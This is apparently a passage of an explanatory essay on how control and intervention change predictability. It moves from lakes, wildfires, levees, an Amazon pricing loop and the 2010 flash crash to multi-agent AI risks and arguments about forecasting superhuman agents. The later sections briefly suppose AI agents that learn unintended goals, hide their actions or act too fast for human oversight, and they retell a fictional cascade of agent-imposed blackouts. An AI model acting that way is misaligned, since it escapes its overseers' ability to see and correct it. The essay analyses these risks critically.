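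The fishery example assumes that steadying the catch makes a collapse more likely. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) uses three computer models to show how this can happen. In each model, the ecosystem changes state if it crosses a threshold, and a manager tries to reduce variation over a few years by correcting for what happened in recent years.

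| Model | What the manager adjusts | What becomes steadier | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Phosphorus from a source such as a sewage plant | Water quality | The lake turns murky at a lower phosphorus load |
| Fishery, version 1 | Environmental shocks to the fish | Catch | The stock collapses at a lower harvest rate |
| Fishery, version 2 | The total catch | Catch | The stock collapses at a lower harvest rate |
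| Rangeland | Woody plants, by burning, cutting or herbicide | Grass | The grass disappears at a lower density of cattle |

The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter the lake each year. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water, and above 1.84 grams the lake becomes permanently murky, with blooms of algae. The manager makes small, brief changes to the phosphorus load to counter recent shocks. This reduces the variance of water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increases it over longer periods. With these slower swings, the lake leaves the clear state at a lower average load than it would without the manager.

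Slow swings are more dangerous because their effects add up. Suppose the phosphorus stored in a lake rises by one unit in a wet year and falls by one unit in a dry year. If wet and dry years alternate, the store never moves by more than one unit. If five wet years come in a row, it rises by five units, although no single year adds more than one. A manager who makes neighbouring years more alike also makes such runs more likely.

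Carpenter and colleagues compare this shift to Bode's limit on linear feedback, but note that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems like theirs. In the second version of the fishery, steadying the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so the slower swings were not the only cause of the earlier collapse.

In the rangeland model, the opposite policy worked better. When the manager reduced slow swings and accepted more year-to-year variation, grass stayed abundant at every simulated density of cattle. As in the grain market, the outcome depends heavily on which variation the intervener removes. The managers who caused the earlier collapses had reduced the variation that people notice most within a budget cycle or a term of office.

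These results all come from a small family of models, and the researchers built the thresholds into them. They show that steadying an ecosystem can bring a collapse closer, but not how many real lakes and fisheries behave this way.

### Losing the warning signs

As an ecosystem approaches a threshold, it often recovers more slowly from each shock. Deviations from normal last longer, so the variance rises, and ecologists can use that rise as a warning. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the warning loses its value if a manager controls the variance.

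For a simple illustration, let a lake's deviation from its normal state follow

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + shock

with shocks of variance 1. If the lake deteriorates and a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the deviations rises from 1.33 to 5.26. Now suppose a manager responds by removing an extra 0.4 of each deviation before the next period. The deviations again carry over by 0.5, and their variance stays at 1.33. Someone who measures only the lake sees no change, as with Friedman's thermostat. Someone who also has the manager's records can see the correction growing from 0 to 0.4 and recognise the danger. Publishing the manager's actions would therefore restore much of the lost warning.

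Suppressing variation also removes the contrasting conditions from which managers learn how an ecosystem works. Carpenter and colleagues cite the Goulburn-Broken region of Australia, where irrigated farming specialised in high-value crops and coped well with the market and climate fluctuations that affect those crops. But it also made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold.

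### Putting out the mild fires

In 1910, the American federal government began a policy of suppressing wildfires. Firefighters can put out mild fires easily, but very intense fires are almost impossible to stop. Wood and brush that would have burned in the mild fires also build up, making later fires more intense.

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, separated these two effects by simulating thousands of fires with identical weather, fuel and starting points, and varying only how hard firefighters tried to put them out. No simulated fire affected the fuel available to later ones, so any difference came from the selective removal of mild fires, which they call the suppression bias.

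On average, maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. It raised average severity as much as 102 years of climate change would without suppression. Suppression reduced the total area burned, but made it grow faster as the climate became drier, by 5.0 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent.

Suppression also concentrated the burned area in very few fires. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of it under maximum suppression and 4 percent with none, so suppression made the total depend heavily on rare events. For a rough calculation, suppose that 100 independent fires start in a year and that they come in only two sizes, one for the largest 1 percent and one for the rest. The standard deviation of the yearly total would then be about 90 percent of its average under maximum suppression and 3 percent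 with none. Both figures are too low, because real fires also vary within each group and share the same weather. Because suppression lowers the average, the standard deviation in hectares would rise by less than these percentages suggest, and could even fall.

The simulated concentration resembles American records, in which 1 percent of fires account for 98 percent of the area burned. But this resemblance does not isolate the effect of firefighting, because people fight fires in almost every landscape. Kreider and colleagues also cite field data from protected areas, where firefighters tend to intervene less and fires are less severe and more varied in their effects, though these areas may differ from other forests in other ways.

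A few field studies come closer to measuring predictability. Higuera, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2015), in *The Changing Strength and Nature of Fire-Climate Relationships*, tested how well climate explained the area burned each year in the northern Rocky Mountains from 1902 to 2008. Their models explained from less than 40 percent to 88 percent of the variation in the logarithm of area burned, depending on the period. The relationship was strong until 1942, weaker from 1943 to 1984, and strong again afterwards.

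Modern firefighting began around the start of the weak period, so it may have broken a relation that forecasters could have used. But the climate was also less favourable to fire in those decades, and less land burned. Higuera and colleagues note that a model can explain a small share of the variation because there is little variation to explain, as happened with American inflation after 1984. The study therefore does not show that forecasts of burned area became less accurate.

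Its other main result is better evidence that the relation between weather and fire changed. When Higuera and colleagues applied models fitted to recent decades to earlier periods, the models predicted too much fire, so the same weather now goes with more burning than it used to. They suggest that more than 40 years with little fire had changed the fuel, and that land use may have contributed. A forecaster in the 1980s who relied on the old relation would have expected too little fire, even though forests cannot anticipate anything.

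Comparing places instead of periods gives a similar result. In *Human presence diminishes the importance of climate in driving fire activity*, Syphard, Keeley and colleagues (2017) fitted separate models to 37 regions of the United States and found that climate explained less of the fire activity where people had a larger presence. People start fires as well as put them out, so this result is not specific to suppression.

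Forecasters can regain some accuracy by taking people into account. In California, according to *Relationships of climate, human activity, and fire history to spatiotemporal variation*, a model based on housing, farmland, roads and power lines predicted local fire probability better (correlation 0.396) than one based on climate (0.302). At those correlations, each model alone left most of the variation unexplained.

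### Levees and the people behind them

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It stops the frequent, moderate floods, but a rare flood can still overtop or break it. In 1945 the geographer Gilbert White described how flood protection encourages people to build on land they would otherwise have avoided, because they expect the levee to protect them. This became known as the levee effect.

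Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance each year of a moderate flood that causes damage of 10, and a 1 percent chance of a large flood that causes damage of 30. A levee then stops all the moderate floods and none of the large ones.

| Situation | Average yearly damage | Forecast error variance |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1.3 | 17.3 |
| Levee, same buildings | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Levee, three times as many buildings | 0.9 | 80.2 |

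The levee at first makes damage smaller and more predictable. After the town has grown, average damage is still lower than before the levee, but the error variance is more than four times as high. Growth of about 40 percent is enough to cancel the gain in predictability. Damage per building remains as predictable as it was just after construction, so an insurer covering a single house would judge the levee differently from one covering the whole town.

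The levee also gives residents fewer chances to learn about the risk. For someone who has lived in the town for 30 years, it raises the chance of never having seen a flood there from 3 percent to 74 percent.

Real levees can increase the risk to individual buildings too. UC Davis reports that the Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind it faced a higher risk of damage than they would have without the levees, because levee failures are so destructive. The levees also push water elsewhere, adding up to 8 feet at Hannibal, Missouri, in the researchers' models. *A river ran through it* finds that American levees change where rivers spill over as well as how far, and can enlarge the flooded area on some rivers. Anyone relying on records from before the levees would then be wrong about which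 places flood.

Knox et al. (2022) report that flood losses in the United States were 2.5 times as high in the second half of the 20th century as in the first, at $3 billion a year, despite billions spent on protection. Population and wealth also grew over that period, so the figure cannot show how much of the increase levees caused.

Official flood maps may have a similar effect to levees. American rules on flood insurance and building depend on whether a property lies inside the "100-year floodplain", the area with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024) argues that this attempt to reduce flood risk can increase it. Any such effect must come from how people respond to the map, since the map doesn't change the river.

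### Management that makes nature easier to predict

Many managed systems are easier to predict than unmanaged ones. An irrigated field depends less on this year's rain, and a town whose levee has not attracted new building can expect steadier costs. Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, notes that Holling and Meffe themselves considered society's control over nature "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit". He also describes an argument against their theory, that managing for one goal can protect the rest of an ecosystem. To protect a single species, for example, a government may have to preserve its whole habitat.

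Fire suppression may also work better than Kreider and colleagues' simulations suggest. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports a Mediterranean simulation in which strong active suppression reduced the burned area by up to about 89 percent and lowered the share burned by large fires. The outcome depends heavily on whether crews can stop intense fires, and Kreider and colleagues assume they almost never can. Hanson (2026), in *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*, says the assumption that a century of suppression caused unprecedented levels of severe fire in those groves needs testing. He works for the Earth Island Institute, an environmental organisation, and the dispute affects proposed legislation that would allow logging in the groves.

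Outcomes can become more destructive without becoming harder to predict. In Kreider and colleagues' simulations, maximum suppression made severity more uniform within each fire, which could make it easier to forecast how badly a given patch of burning forest will be damaged. A permanently murky lake is also easier to forecast than one that switches between clear and murky water. A system is hardest to predict when it is close enough to a threshold that nobody knows when it will cross.

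Managers can also remove less of the variation. Kreider and colleagues tested a policy of letting mild fires burn and concentrating on suppressing the more intense ones. Compared with no suppression, it reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by 15 to 17 percent, and it spread the burned area more evenly across fires than any other policy they tested. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* likewise finds that more burning in mild years gives crews more opportunities to stop later fires. Letting mild fires burn produces light smoke more often, and it is not always safe near houses.

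Holling looked for a case in which tight control lasts and found one in the body temperature of birds and mammals. These animals hold their temperature nearly constant and can survive internal temperatures across a range of only about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with about 40 for land animals that do not regulate theirs. Their control has made them less resilient in Holling's sense, yet they have flourished for millions of years. It requires them to use about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals, and it never stops while they are alive. A hatchery or levee, by contrast, depends on people who may cut its budget after enough years without trouble.

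## Case reports: trading algorithms and AI agents

Programs that set prices or trade shares react to one another within a day or a fraction of a second, whereas the managers of a forest or a river may wait decades to see the effects of their decisions. The programs also often leave detailed records, which outsiders have used in a few cases to reconstruct how events got out of control.

### A $23 million book about flies

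In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes tracking the prices and working out the pricing rules of the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook.

Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

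0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The prices rose by about 27 percent a day, doubling roughly every three days. On the second day, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Applying the two multipliers for eight more rounds gives a figure within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, so they explain almost everything Eisen saw.

Each rule was sensible by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy to sell and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings, and Eisen suspects that it did not own the book. In that case, it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it would have needed a markup. If profnath had kept its price at $100, bordeebook would have charged $127.06 and stayed there. But with both programs running, each price depended only on the other and not on what a buyer might pay. If profnath had instead undercut its rival by more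 than 21 percent, the product of the two multipliers would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

Such rules were common. For example, Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use outside software to keep their prices $1 below their rivals'. If two rivals both did this, the price would fall by a dollar at every step.

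The price was extremely volatile, but once Eisen knew the rules he could predict it to five significant digits. His method failed on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 instead of the $23.66 million its rule implied. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath had noticed what was happening. The largest forecast error of the episode therefore came from a person correcting the problem, at a time nobody could have predicted from the rules. If the loop started near $106 and ran once a day, it had been running for about six weeks when Eisen's colleague found it.

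Neither seller was trying to steer the market for the book. The case is evidence about how automatic rules interact, and the result would have been the same if both sellers had wanted a steady price but programmed these multipliers.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling amid worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m., the main indices fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate American futures and share markets, published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) is an edited summary.

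The trouble started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

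Such a rule works well if high volume means many investors want to buy. But some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and seldom hold many contracts for long. They soon resold what they had bought, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

As a simple illustration, suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale, and the algorithm responds by selling another 0.09k contracts in the next minute. If k is 3, each sale leads to only 0.27 further sales and the effect dies out. Once k exceeds about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling grows by itself, as the book's price did. At the worst moment, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

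| Time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes, while the price is rising rapidly |
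| 3:08 | The price is almost back where it was before the drop |

The selling spread because some firms bought cheap E-minis while selling the shares that make up the index. As share prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, as they were designed to do when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A single firm that pauses protects itself and does little harm to others, but when many paused at once, few buyers remained. Some orders to sell at any price met only placeholder bids of one cent, which market makers had posted because exchange rules required them to quote a price. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

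The crash affected short-term forecasts more than forecasts for the end of the day. The Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent at 2:30, and the main indices closed about 3 percent down. A prediction at 2:30 that prices would stay where they were would have been wrong by about half a percentage point at the close, but by at least 5 points at 2:45.

### A known halt and an unknown cancellation rule

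Exchanges intervened in two ways that day. One was a five-second halt in E-mini trading, under a rule set in advance by CME, the company that runs the market. CME's system stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant 6 index points. During the halt, traders could enter and withdraw orders but could not trade. The market then reopened with an auction, and prices stabilised immediately. The regulators credit the halt with giving traders time to reassess, but one recovery is not enough to establish what would have happened without it.

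After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. This protected people who had sold good shares for a cent. But during the crash, traders did not know which trades would stand. A firm that had bought shares in one market and sold a related product in another could have one trade cancelled and be left with the other. Participants told the regulators that this uncertainty made them less willing to trade. In the terms used for the grain market, the cancellations were benign but added policy noise. The Securities and Exchange Commission later approved more objective rules for cancelling trades, which reduced the noise while still allowing cancellations.

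### What caused the crash and what made it worse

Regulators concluded that executing a large order automatically can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, and investors increasing theirs bought about 50,000. The algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without those sales, buying would have slightly exceeded selling if everyone else had acted the same.

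But others may have sold because the price was already falling, and the timing only partly fits the fund's order. The steepest falls came nine minutes or more after the algorithm started. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the halt, mostly while the price was recovering, so its selling was not always enough to cause a crash. Waddell & Reed, the asset manager that the press identified as the seller, denied responsibility. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm says it was one of about 250 trading E-minis at the time, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

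The fund's order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts was very large compared with net purchases by investors who wanted to keep what they bought. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, said that traders exchanged about 1.6 million contracts between 2 and 3 p.m. Eastern time. The order was under 5 percent of that, which seems to support the firm, but much of the volume came from firms passing contracts back and forth. Total volume therefore overstates how much the market could absorb, and net purchases are a better comparison. The crash most plausibly needed both the order and an unusually thin market.

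High-frequency traders are the other suspected cause of the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Using data from the three days before the crash, they picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. How an account traded during the crash therefore could not affect its classification.

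Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings changed as the price moved. The relation was the same during the fall as on the three previous days, but for slower intermediaries it changed. The faster traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or before it, and the slower intermediaries held at most 1,500.

A forecaster who had studied high-frequency traders on the three calm days could therefore have predicted their behaviour on 6 May quite well and still failed to predict the crash. Reselling within minutes does little harm while other buyers are waiting, but it added to the downward pressure on prices when investors wanted to sell 30,000 more contracts than other investors wanted to buy.

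This does not clear high-frequency traders of all responsibility, since an unchanged trading rule can still make a fall worse. An earlier version of the same paper (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) said that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version makes no causal claims about traders' holdings and prices, because each influences the other. It also cites other explanations for the crash, including a breakdown in the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index, and unusually one-sided trading in the hours beforehand. These are compatible with the official explanation, because a market under such strain would have been less able to absorb a large order.

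### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The programs in both cases followed fixed rules short enough to fit on a single line. Recent AI agents are mostly built around large language models, which plan a step towards a goal, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in early 2025, described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, although some already traded valuable assets or recommended actions to military commanders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 organisations were using agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and that some agents were dealing with unknown counterparts on the open internet.

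One of the seven risk factors in *Multi-Agent Risks* is "destabilising dynamics", which covers agents that adapt to one another and so produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour. It has five forms:

- feedback loops, with the flash crash as the main example;
- cycles, in which strategies keep going round without settling;
- chaos;
- phase transitions, in which a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves;
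- distributional shift, in which an agent meets behaviour unlike anything in its training, often because other agents have changed.

The example of cycles comes from automated bidding. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. *Multi-Agent Risks* cites work in which bidding programs that learned from experience did not settle on bidding their true values. The auction's designers could then no longer rely on bidders to bid their true values, which was why they had chosen this format.

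Chaos is common in the mathematical models of learning described earlier, but *Multi-Agent Risks* states that, as far as its contributors knew, nobody had seen it in the frontier AI systems of the time. This is weak evidence that chaos cannot occur in those systems because, according to the same paper, developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and chaos between agents cannot appear in a test of only one. The paper also predates the agents of 2026, which are much more capable and more widely used.

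*Multi-Agent Risks* also warns that many apparently separate agents may run on a few models and therefore act alike. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a 10 percent chance of selling one share on a given day. If they decide independently, a forecaster who predicts 100 sales will typically be wrong by about 9. If they all make the same decision, the typical error is 300. But a forecaster who can run the same model on the same information might predict the decision exactly. Shared models could therefore make markets much harder for outsiders to predict, but easier for anyone with access to the model.

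Suggested remedies resemble those for financial markets. Regulators could require automatic pauses, limit how often agents learn from new data, or stagger their updates. Staggered updates would help prevent what happened to the three grain-reserve governments, which overshot because they corrected the same error together.

### Agents that answer to different organisations

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as on a shared marketplace. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure where no one is in charge. They warn that agents from different organisations can interact in ways that cause failures beyond any one organisation's controls.

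The three situations also differ in what a forecaster can know. An organisation that runs all the agents can inspect their instructions and stop any agent. On a shared marketplace, an organisation knows the common rules but may not know what its competitors have told their agents to do. On the open internet, it may not even know how many agents are acting, like the grain merchants who faced a covert reserve. Publishing instructions would help less than it did in the grain market, because language models can respond differently to small changes in wording and do not always behave consistently when repeating a task. An agent can therefore add policy noise even if everyone has read its instructions.

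The framework organises possible failures and lists who could prevent them. It does not measure how often they happen, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence for some of them. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* illustrates the worry with a fictional disaster set in 2028. A cloud provider fails, its customers' agents rent servers elsewhere, and agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock them out. Companies switch to their own machines, and the extra demand for electricity leads agents at power utilities to impose blackouts. Every agent does what its owner wanted. The story resembles the automatic pauses of 2010, but it is fiction and so is not evidence that real agents would react this way.

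Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own. On average, they gave each of 24 risks, including risks from several interacting agents, at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

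These figures summarise opinions about harm, and participants did not estimate how predictable AI agents would be. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants also rated only risks they knew about, which may have raised the estimates further.

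### How far a single case can go

The case of the book on flies shows that two reasonable pricing rules can produce an absurd price, because two known multipliers reproduce nearly all of the rise. The flash crash is harder to explain because several things changed at once. In the previous 12 months, only two single-day sales of E-minis had been as large as the one on 6 May, and the same fund group made one of them. For that earlier sale, the group used human traders and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The 6 May order was carried out faster, without regard to price, and in a market under stress. With so few comparable orders, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

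Eisen investigated the book only because its price was ridiculously high. If the two multipliers had pushed the price down instead, his colleague would have bought a cheap book and nobody would have written about it. He thought it very unlikely that this was the only upward spiral, and he was probably right, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

Kirilenko and colleagues could compare the crash with three ordinary days because a single exchange had recorded every E-mini trade. A company that runs all the agents in a system could keep a similar log. When agents from many organisations interact on the open internet, each operator may have records of only its own agents, and investigators would have to combine those records to establish who reacted to whom.

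## The argument about several superhuman AI agents

Most of the interveners described so far were no better at forecasting than the people around them. A superhuman AI agent, one that plans and predicts better than any person, might reach its target so reliably that people could forecast the result without understanding its methods. Nobody has observed several such agents trying to steer an economy, so the debate relies on theory, games and evidence from weaker systems.

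### A predictable destination by an unpredictable path

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an observer can predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Yudkowsky can guess Garry Kasparov's chess moves no better than an ordinary grandmaster's, because in both cases he can only look for the best move he can find. Yet he expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the next turn, but she can be confident that she will reach the airport.

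*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* applies the same reasoning to AIs that steer the real world. It argues that as these AIs get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will get what they want.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, explains how both can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On any turn, the forecaster makes the same prediction for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A surprising move is probably a blunder if the random player makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength that the forecaster missed.

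The argument requires three things:

- The forecaster knows the agent's goal.
- The agent is powerful enough to reach it.
- No agent of similar ability is steering towards something else.

The destination must also be what the forecaster wants to predict. Knowing that the car is going to the airport does little to help a shopkeeper predict whether it will pass her shop. Many people would be in her position if an AI agent managed the economy. The agent might reliably deliver low inflation and full employment, but a worker still could not predict whether his own job would exist next year.

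### What an equal opponent does to the forecast

Chess ratings show how much the forecast depends on one player's advantage. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The last column gives the error variance of a forecast of the result if no game ends in a draw.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Forecast error variance |
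|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the weaker player improves by 400 points and catches up, the error variance triples, even though the players' goals have not changed and the standard of play has risen. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that professional sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a fully predictable sport. If ten equally strong agents each want a different outcome, the best guess about which one will succeed is right one time in ten.

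Evenly matched opponents can still produce a predictable result if they usually draw. If nine games in ten between two equals are draws, the error variance of the score is only 0.025, less than a third of what it is when one player is 400 points ahead. Two equally powerful AI agents might likewise hold each other in a stable deadlock. But chess has a rule that turns a deadlock into a draw. When two agents disagree about the price of grain, the market will always end up with some price, and forecasters have to predict it.

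### How a forecaster could know the goal

Anyone can infer Deep Blue's goal from the rules of chess. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that outside games, a forecaster who claims to know an AI's goal has already assumed that its behaviour can be predicted. If a goal is just a summary of how the system tends to behave, then predicting its behaviour from its goal is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, the forecaster has to find out what it learned. Their example is a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to value red floors, in which case it will paint the floor once someone gives it red paint.

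This objection weakens the argument from chess but does not defeat it. People often infer goals from past behaviour, as the visitor does with her friend, and these inferences are mostly right while circumstances stay similar. But the forecast can be no more reliable than the inference. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that an agent wants a certain outcome, and gives the agent a 91 percent chance of achieving it if so. If the outcome would not happen otherwise, they should give it only about a 55 percent chance.

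Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that no method for predicting a highly intelligent system can exist. They assume that no such system can be certain of the result of its deliberation in advance. If a simple method could predict its behaviour, the system could apply the method to itself and skip the deliberation, which contradicts the assumption. They consider the assumption intuitively plausible but do not prove it. Forecasters also do not need certainty for most purposes, because a small error variance is enough.

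Some forecasts do not require knowing an agent's final goal. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. A forecaster could similarly expect AI agents with very different goals to acquire energy and computing power.

### Chaos limits every agent

Even a superhuman agent cannot predict everything it might want to control. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a popular story in which an AI says something that slightly changes one person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. The paper argues that no intelligence could plan this, because the chain would pass through a chaotic system at some point.

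AI Impacts calculates that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times (5¹²) and is as large as the disks. Measuring the ball's position 125 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three bounces.

AI Impacts puts the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days and suspects that human brains are partly chaotic too. Neurons can behave chaotically within less than a second, but nobody has shown how unpredictable this makes people's decisions. If some decisions are inherently unpredictable, an AI could not manipulate people by simulating them and choosing the words that work best. AI Impacts presents its list of arguments as a starting point for discussion.

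Chaos may also reduce the advantage that the argument from chess requires. AI Impacts discusses a claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other skills, such as charisma, and doubts that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligent AI.

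### Steering what nobody can predict

An agent that can nudge the ball can keep it on an intended path without forecasting 12 bounces ahead. Suppose the agent measures the ball's deviation from that path before every bounce and nudges the ball to cancel five times the measured deviation. After each bounce, the only deviation left is five times the latest measurement error. If that error is the size of an atom, the ball stays within a few atoms of its path for as long as the agent keeps doing this. The nudges are also tiny, because an unstable system responds strongly to small pushes. Anyone who knows the intended path can then predict the ball's position a hundred bounces ahead. A powerful agent can therefore make a chaotic system easier for everyone to predict, if they know where it is steering the system.

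This kind of control requires continual observation. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would require adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainty grew. If the pinball agent stops observing for 12 bounces, the atom-sized error again grows as large as the disks.

Control also fails if a second agent makes the same correction. The next deviation is then

5x − 5x − 5x = −5x

which grows as fast as it would if nobody had intervened. To keep the ball on its path, the agents' combined correction has to be between four and six times the deviation, so even an agent acting alone can be wrong by at most 20 percent. In a system where deviations merely persist, the combined correction can be anything between zero and twice the deviation. Interveners in a chaotic system therefore have much less room for mistakes about one another.

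An agent that is fast enough can still control the ball when someone else bumps the table at random, because it sees the effect and cancels it before it grows. Other agents disrupt this control when they respond to the same deviation or want the ball to go somewhere else.

### Four premises

The argument that several superhuman agents would make the world harder for people to predict has four premises, and each rests partly on conjecture.

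| Premise | Support | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| People do not see what the agents observe and do in time to use it | Calculations and records of covert intervention show that this adds forecast error | AI agents would keep their actions hidden, or act too fast for disclosure to help |
| People are unsure of the agents' goals | Training can produce a goal that the developers did not intend | Doubts would remain after years of observation |
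| The agents adapt quickly to one another | Proofs and simulations of fast learners produce chaos in some games | Far more capable agents would behave like those learners |
| People cannot follow the agents' reasons | Anyone who could predict all of a stronger program's chess moves could play as well as it does | No simpler summary of the reasons would be good enough for forecasting |

Only the third premise requires more than one agent. Even a single agent with secret actions and an unclear goal would be hard to predict. If the third premise is false, several agents may still be hard to predict, but mainly for reasons that apply to each one separately.

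The third premise is also the one that superhuman ability could most easily undermine. The simulated players whose behavior became chaotic followed fixed learning rules without predicting the results. A more capable agent could foresee the instability and learn more slowly. But competition may prevent this, since an agent that adapts slowly can lose to a faster one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a similar point about financial markets, where competition leads firms to use trading programs that act much faster than the people supervising them.

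Even if all four premises are true, they give good reason to expect only that several agents would be harder to forecast than one dominant agent with a known goal, not that the world would be harder to forecast than it is without any such agents. Agents that prevented epidemics and financial panics would remove a lot of variation that nobody can foresee today.

### Agents with the same benign goal

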